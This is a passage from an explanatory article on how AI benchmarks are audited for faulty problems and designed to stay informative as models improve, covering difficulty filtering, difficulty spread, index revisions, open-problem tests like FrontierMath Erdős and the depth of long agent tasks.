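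Truong and colleagues also use two related measures. One is the correlation between success on a problem and the total score. The other compares how strongly success on a problem is associated with success on all the others against what chance would produce. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, each measure missed some of the faults people had already identified, so combining them helps.

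Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious problems in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this search worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault. In GSM8K, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation lost credit. A safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored better. In a Thai exam, one answer option contained an error, apparently because scanning software had misread a seven as a three.

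The method works less well on the hardest problems, which most need checking. If every model fails a problem, the results don't vary and no correlation can be calculated, as happened with many of the FrontierMat problems. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models built by at least ten organisations, but only a few models may solve anything on a new research-level test. A valid problem that needs a different skill can also produce a negative correlation. And if the newest models pass an unfair test from memory, the correlation will be positive and the problem will look sound.

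Language models can help find faulty problems by reading them. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models compare the instructions, solutions and graders of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system for both question sets and agent tasks. Such checks don't require that any model has solved the problem, but an AI auditor may misread the problem in the same way as the models that failed it. Dan and colleagues had engineers examine all 200 tasks that their AI-assisted audits flagged in the final round, and 45 of the complaints were wrong.

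### Does this favour small tests?

The audits give good reason to check each problem carefully, which is easier with a small test. Programmers wrote the original SWE-bench tests to confirm their own fixes, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Having someone solve each problem without seeing the answer, as two experts do for Riemann-Bench, would expose many of the faults these audits found. For example, an engineer who had read only the description would have been unlikely to name a new function `get_annotation`.

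But small tests written by experts also contained many errors. Reviewers found errors in 30 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 questions (60%) and in 21 of the 56 they read from CritPt (38%). They found errors in 13% to 26% of questions in the three sets based on existing exercises, but they read only the questions that models failed in those sets, so the true figures may be higher. On HLE-Physics, where they also read only the failed questions, 86 of 202 (43%) had errors. Research questions may be especially prone to errors, because specialists leave out conventions that seem obvious to them and few other people can spot what is missing. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports defects in 28 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, another small test.

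A small set is easier to repair. The reviewers fixed 29 of the 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of the 21 in CritPt, sometimes just by adding a missing assumption. But repairing larger sets is also becoming practical. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve each repaired version from the new instructions. This gives a large test some of the protection of Riemann-Bench's double check, at least for the flagged tasks.

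Not all the hard problems were faulty. OpenAI's engineers found no serious fault in 56 of the 138 tasks they audited. In the corrected physics sets, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on each of 45 questions. On one of these, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

Sound, difficult problems can also separate models that an easier set can't. Dan and colleagues chose 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, after experts removed three doubtful ones. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the other 591 tasks, but solved 46 and 30 of these 51, respectively. The top four systems were still too close to rank, so removing the faults also removed most of the apparent room for improvement at the frontier. The same thing happened in physics, although Ansari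 and colleagues warn against treating the high scores as evidence of research ability. When they tested similar AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents didn't fully solve any.

A benchmark's users need to know whether anyone has checked both the failures and the successes. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaned set of problems. The second score would be especially useful near the top of a leaderboard, where a few broken problems can shift scores by more than the gap between two models.

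### Why OpenAI links these errors to safety

OpenAI uses capability scores to help decide whether to release models and add safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. If tests reject correct work, a model can seem less capable than it is, and the company may add safeguards too late. If models pass by recalling answers or because the tests are weak, the company may overestimate what they can do and misdirect its research. Anthropic also uses capability tests to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It limits the harm that one faulty benchmark can do by combining these tests with expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks.

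## How problem choice keeps a test informative as models improve

Repairing a benchmark makes its scores more accurate, but it can also show that the best models have little room left to improve on it, as it did when Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. To keep measuring progress, designers have to change the problems. They can keep only the problems that models fail, spread the problems over a range of difficulty, replace part of the test every few months, ask for a different kind of work, or make each task longer.

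### Keeping only what current models fail

The simplest method is to write more problems than the test needs, run current models on all of them, and discard the ones that most models solve. Schmidt (2026) did this in *ActuBench* for actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. Language models wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, and Schmidt kept the 100 on which 50 models had the lowest average accuracy.

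Four of the 50 models still tied for first place with 98%. Many of the others were small or old, so a question's low average mostly meant that weak models failed it. The models averaged 94.1% on the easiest question that passed the filter. A filter based on the ten best models would have chosen questions that were harder for them.

Dropping questions that all the leading models solve makes a test cheaper to run, but it improves the ranking only if the designer uses the money saved to add new hard questions.

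Filtering can also make equally able models look unequal. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and whether one model gets a question right is independent of whether the others do. The designer tests A and B and keeps the 360 questions that at least one of them misses. A and B each solve 160 of these, or 44%. Model C, which wasn't used in the filtering, solves 80% of them.

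Retesting A and B would remove only the part of this bias that comes from luck. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of 100 questions will fail about 10 on its first attempt, then solve about 9 of those 10 on its second. But A will keep failing any question it can't answer. The safest remedy is to filter the questions with one group of models and rank a different group.

The bias is smaller when models fail the same questions. If A, B and C all missed the same 200, the filter would lower their scores equally. In ActuBench, each model made up only a fiftieth of the average, but related models tend to share weaknesses. Schmidt tested 13 models through OpenAI and 2 through Cohere. A question that only the OpenAI models missed would average 74% accuracy, while one that only the Cohere models missed would average 96%, so the filter was more likely to keep questions that exposed the OpenAI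 models' weaknesses. Any model released later has the same advantage as model C.

Broken questions pass through such a filter easily because models fail them. About 15% of the generated questions still had a reported fault after one attempt at repair, and Schmidt marked them but left them in the pool. On the hardest question in the final set, the models averaged 7.8%, although guessing among four options would give 25%. Either a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key could explain that score.

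Schmidt separated the strongest models better with open-ended questions. Models had to write their own answers to another 100 questions, all calculations, and a judge model compared these with the reference answers. The best score was 87%. Because the questions and the format both changed, the lower scores don't show how much the answer options had helped.

Designers can also choose topics by looking at where models fail. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) built a program that looks for topics that models translate badly. It finds a text on one of about 3,000 topics, has Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translate it, and has Gemini 2.5 Pro score the results. It then either returns to the topic with the worst translations so far or tries a new one. The program found topics, such as the difference between a prison and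 a jail, that were almost as hard as the hardest in the collection, with 6% of the work of a full search.

The hard topics were largely the same for different models, which limits the bias against the models used in the search. The ten topics hardest for Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked about 10th on average for Google Translate and 31st for Gemma 3. But all three systems come from Google, so the overlap may be smaller for another company's model. The overlap was also smaller between languages, as the ten topics hardest to translate into Chinese ranked 314th on average for German. A test built this way is good for finding weaknesses, but its average score doesn't measure how well a model handles ordinary translation work.

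### Spreading problems over a range of difficulty

A filter keeps only the harder problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that designers should control the whole distribution of difficulty. They place each problem on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat a benchmark score as the average of a model's success rates on those problems. The score therefore depends on how many problems there are at each difficulty. If two models tie on easy problems and differ by 20 points on hard ones, their scores will differ by 2 points on a test with 90% easy problems and by 10 points on a test with equal numbers of each.

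An evaluator can limit this distortion by comparing the benchmark with a target, meaning the mix of difficulty that matters for the intended use. Sun and colleagues prove that

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the target| ≤ L × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the problems would have to move along the scale to match the target. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. Moving a problem by a distance d changes the gap by at most L × d, and averaging over the problems gives the bound L × W. For MATH-500, W is 0.164 if the target is an even spread. With L = 0.5, the observed gap could be wrong by up to 8.2 points, so a model that leads by more than that on the target would also lead on MATH-500.

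When an evaluator has no particular use in mind, Sun and colleagues recommend spreading problems evenly across the difficulty scale. Any other target gives some stretch of the scale less weight, and the models might differ mostly there, so only the even spread preserves the average gap in the worst case. Which problems count as evenly spread depends on how the scale is built. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the one-parameter item response model and then rescale it. Using the share of models that fail each problem instead would give a different set.

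### Improvements that fall between problems

A test can also miss progress because it has no problems at the right difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has no problems with difficulty between 0.40 and 0.55, and further training improves a model only in that range. The model's chance of solving each existing problem stays the same, so no number of repeated runs can reveal the improvement. If the improvement covers a range wider than the largest gap, at least one problem must fall inside it, and the change will show up with enough runs. Sun and colleagues prove that the width of the largest gap is the exact boundary between these two cases.

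They measured 25 benchmarks, using 12 models for most of them and published results for the agent tests. Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Six of those eight have 50 problems or fewer, so their gaps are mostly due to their small size. If 30 problems fell on the scale at random, the largest gap would average about 0.13, and the gaps in three recent years of the AIME were between 0.12 and 0.18. HumanEval is a clearer case of poor coverage because its largest gap, 0.165, is nearly five times what chance would produce with 164 problems.

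The theorem describes a worst case, which is unlikely under the item response model used to estimate difficulty. In that model, greater ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty. For a small improvement, the increase is more than half its maximum across a range of difficulty about 3.5 units wide. The largest difficulty gap in the 2024 AIME would be that wide only if the whole scale covered about 20 units, roughly twice the distance between a 99% and a 1% chance of success. A general improvement would therefore usually show up on neighbouring problems. The test could still miss an improvement in one narrow skill, but detecting it would require problems on that skill, and adding other problems of the same difficulty wouldn't help.

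Sun and colleagues also propose BenchFill, a method for filling gaps. A language model rewrites existing problems whose difficulty is near the middle of a gap. BenchFill then estimates the difficulty of the new versions by running models of known ability on them, and starts the next round from the versions closest to the target difficulty. After up to eight rounds, it proposes the closest version. Another model checks the answer, and human experts review the problem before it enters the benchmark.

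On eight benchmarks, adding three problems to each reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed problems would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. The team also used BenchFill to expand each of three AIME sets from 30 problems to between 50 and 53.

These results show that BenchFill can hit a chosen difficulty, but they don't show that the longer tests detect more real improvements. Rewritten problems may depend on the same trick as their originals and so add little information. BenchFill also picks the version whose estimated difficulty is nearest the target, so that version's true difficulty is probably further from the target than the estimate suggests. And BenchFill can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a problem that is too hard for every model used in the estimate, though frontier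 tests will soon need such problems.

### An even spread or everything at the frontier

An even spread of difficulty wastes many problems if the goal is to compare today's best models. Suppose a test has 100 problems, each with a discrimination of 1, and the best current model has an ability of 0. The table shows the standard error of the best model's estimated ability under three designs, now and after models improve.

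| Ability of the best model | All problems at 0 | Spread evenly from −4 to 4 | Spread evenly from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

A test with every problem at today's frontier is the most precise now, but it loses that advantage once the best model has improved by 2 units. After 4 units, its error is nearly twice that of the full spread. A test that starts at the frontier and extends upwards stays useful throughout, and it becomes more precise as models reach the middle of its range.

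That design is hard to build because many of its problems must be too difficult for any current model. The designer can't tell from results how difficult those problems are, or whether they are broken, and must rely on expert judgment. The easier half of the full spread provides less and less information about the leading models as they improve, but a developer needs it to follow a model through training or to compare smaller models. An adaptive test can include both ranges in its pool and skip most of the problems that are too easy or too hard for a given model.

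### Revising the test and losing the old scale

A designer who can't predict how fast models will improve can revise the test over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026 and version 5, a weighted combination of nine tests, in October. For version 5, the company added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three others.

One upgrade replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole difference came from knowledge, where they scored 58% and 50%. Adjusting the share of reasoning and knowledge questions can therefore change how a test ranks models, even if the questions themselves stay the same.

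For research physics, the index uses a private part of CritPt v2, a revised edition of the CritPt challenges. Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. This is a mild form of filtering by failure, because a question stays if any of the 35 attempts at it fails. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%.

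If both models would solve all 30 of the removed questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the original 70. Removing those questions widened the gap from about 6 points to 11 and raised the apparent headroom from 16 points to 28. The test now separates the models more in the index, but the evidence about which is better at physics is unchanged because they still differ on exactly the same questions. A score of 72% on 40 questions has a standard error of about 7 points.

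Artificial Analysis also replaced saturated and public questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and false answers, with new ones. Private test sets or withheld answers now account for 60% of the whole index. That makes direct memorisation harder, although the evidence that privacy delays saturation is weak.

The revision made the index more sensitive. Artificial Analysis runs models at different effort settings, which control how much computation they use. Between the lowest and highest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain rose from 10 points to 20. Because the models are the same, the larger gains must come mainly from the change in the test.

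For the same reason, a score on version 5 can't be compared with an earlier one. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. Artificial Analysis wrote that such models "fall further behind in v5", which a reader could mistake for a change in the models. If the index is a simple weighted average, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 and the new Terminal-Bench-Science account for about 8 points of the 12-point gap, although they carry only 35% of the weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weights entry, had the highest score of any entry on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index.

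The usual way to connect two versions of a test is to run some models on both. If a model scored 70 on the old version and 50 on the new one, a later model that scores 55 on the new version is stronger, even though 55 is less than 70. But that doesn't mean it would have scored 75 on the old version, because the revision doubled some score gaps and quadrupled another. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Any such scale assumes that different tests measure the same underlying ability.

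Revision also takes constant work. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for a saturated test, passed 80% in less than a year. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

### Changing the kind of problem

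New questions in an old format may saturate quickly, so some designers change the format. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional format as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts at most several hours. It argues that this format is obsolete and that a new test should drop at least one of these features by adding images, setting longer tasks, accepting work that is hard to grade, or going beyond what human experts can do.

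In one test that added images, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, gave models the instruction manual, and asked them to name the step that first used each piece. The best model scored around 40%, while people seemed to need well under half an hour. Such tests take little work to make and grade, but they measure vision and spatial reasoning, so a low score isn't evidence that models have room to improve in mathematics.

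Longer inputs have already proved a less durable way to keep a test difficult. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of keeping track of a large amount of data, where earlier scores had been below 40%. Epoch AI suggests having models play a long series of matches of a game instead, because people become good at a game by playing it repeatedly.

Including work that is hard to grade can reveal differences that a right-or-wrong score misses. In the October 2026 round of First Proof, at least one system solved each problem correctly, but the referees also judged writing and citations. They found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of those from ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model. ProofCouncil had the most correct answers, yet a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. These measures still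 left room for improvement when correctness scores had little left, but they required thirty experts to meet for two days.

### Problems that nobody has solved

To test models beyond the level of human experts, a benchmark can use open problems whose answers can be checked. A program can often check an answer even when no solution is known. For example, if the task is to find an object with certain properties, the program only has to confirm that the object has them. FrontierMath: Open Problems uses this approach, and a panel of mathematicians judges how significant each problem is. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that a fixed collection of problems provides a "denominator" for AI results in mathematics, since an announced proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve.

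A report of a model's results on open problems should also state how many problems the model was given. The model behind OpenAI's October release produced results on about 9% of the open problems it was given. Leech and colleagues contrast this with the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Readers can learn little from rates this far apart unless they know how the company chose the problems.

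Open problems have their own weaknesses as a way to rank models. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first solution in Epoch AI's collection, to a problem that mathematicians had rated "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were then each found to solve it at least some of the time. A problem can therefore separate no models while they all fail it, then separate few once several solve it. Access is also uneven, because OpenAI is the only company that has bought the checking programs and so could test possible answers privately before submitting one.

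FrontierMath Erdős replaces these separate programs with one method of checking. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

At launch in September, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the benchmark's 68 open problems, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Two successes are too few to show that Astra would do better than the others on another set of open problems, so the benchmark started close to stagnation. The two proofs are still important because mathematicians care about these particular conjectures.

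Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Together with the benchmark run, these attempts cost over $220,000, and Astra solved 5 of the problems at least once. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. A single attempt per problem can therefore miss problems that a model can solve.

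By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, a quarter of the set, in about two months. Many of the solutions came in OpenAI's October release. The count includes work outside the official budget, so not all 17 are benchmark results.

Published solutions will enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI says it can deal with this by removing any conjecture that someone solved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. That prevents models from reproducing known proofs, but it brings back the bias of filtering by failure. All five of Astra's successes are among the 17 solved conjectures, so its score on the other 51 is zero by construction. A future model that solves one of the 51 will appear to beat Astra even if the two are equally able. Running Astra again on the remaining problems would remove the part of this bias that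 comes from luck.

A failure on this benchmark is also hard to interpret, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof about distances between points, found by an OpenAI model. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find the right idea and still run out of money before it finishes the formal proof.

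### Scores without a fixed maximum

Some tasks have no final answer, only better and worse solutions. Epoch AI points to AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI agents can improve other models through further training. A model that matches the human baseline on such a test can still exceed it.

Removing the maximum score doesn't guarantee that scores will keep separating models. There is a limit to how fast a program can run, and if several models come close to it, their results will bunch together just as they do near 100%. Because that limit is unknown, the designer would have trouble telling whether the models were near it or had stopped improving.

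The method of combining task scores also matters more when scores have no maximum. Suppose model A doubles the speed of all ten programs in a test, while model B makes one program 20 times faster and leaves the other nine unchanged. B scores higher on the ordinary average, 2.9 to 2. A scores higher on the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, by 2 to 1.35. A buyer who runs many different programs should probably prefer A, but one whose computing bill comes mostly from that single program should prefer B.

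### Making the tasks longer

Tasks with more steps don't always require more sustained reasoning, though longer tasks are a popular way to make tests harder for AI agents. Huang and colleagues sampled 734 terminal tasks from six datasets to see how many had depth, meaning steps that depend on reading earlier output. In two of the four machine-generated datasets, an agent could pass nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks by sending every command at once, without reading any output.

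Common measures of length don't show this. The TMax dataset's creators reported an average of 16.3 turns per task, yet at least half of the solved tasks that Huang and colleagues sampled from it needed only one turn. Automatic generation mostly made tasks longer. The median reference solution was 68 lines long in the generated datasets and 17 in those that people had written or reviewed, but the generated datasets had no larger a share of deep tasks.

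The audit could estimate depth only for the 296 of 610 generated tasks that a model solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may be much deeper. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks that needed special hardware or large downloads, so the result doesn't cover every kind of terminal work.

Depth seems to make tasks harder. Among 105 solved tasks from the two datasets that people had written or reviewed, deeper tasks tended to have lower pass rates for other models after adjusting for the amount of work, with a rank correlation of −0.31. The number of turns a model happened to take had almost no relation to pass rates after adjusting for depth. Part of the link between depth and difficulty may come from the method, because an agent got at most two runs at each turn limit, so a hard task could look deeper than it was through bad luck.

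To create deeper tasks, Huang and colleagues had an AI agent work inside real software and write each task in stages, with later stages depending on the results of earlier ones. The agent carried out each stage before describing it, and each stage had to include a step where the usual approach fails in a way that can be discovered only by running the commands. This produced 105 tasks for about $1.08 each, not counting the cost of testing them. All the new tasks whose depth the team could measure needed at least 20 turns, and most needed 40 or more.

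Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of its runs on the new tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. Much of the 30-point range comes from a smaller gap at each stage that compounds over the run. Sonnet completed a typical stage 88% of the time and GLM 74%, and over six stages these rates multiply to about 46% and 16%.

A wider gap can be weaker evidence. Suppose two models have those success rates on 105 tasks of six independent stages each. Scoring whole tasks gives an expected gap of 30 points, or about 5 standard errors. Scoring all 630 stages separately gives an expected gap of only 14 points, but that is 6.4 standard errors because there are six times as many results. Whole-task scoring is still the right choice for a buyer who needs finished work, since a correct fourth stage is of little use after a failed third one. To rank models with as few tasks as possible, an evaluator would do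 better to score each stage, starting the next one from a correct state whenever the agent fails.

Of the 90 new tasks with results from all six models, 29 had no successful run. These tasks seem to leave room for future agents to improve, and they can be solved, because Huang and colleagues accepted a task only if its reference solution passed every stage in a fresh environment. That check doesn't test whether the grader accepts other correct solutions, so someone still has to read the failed attempts.
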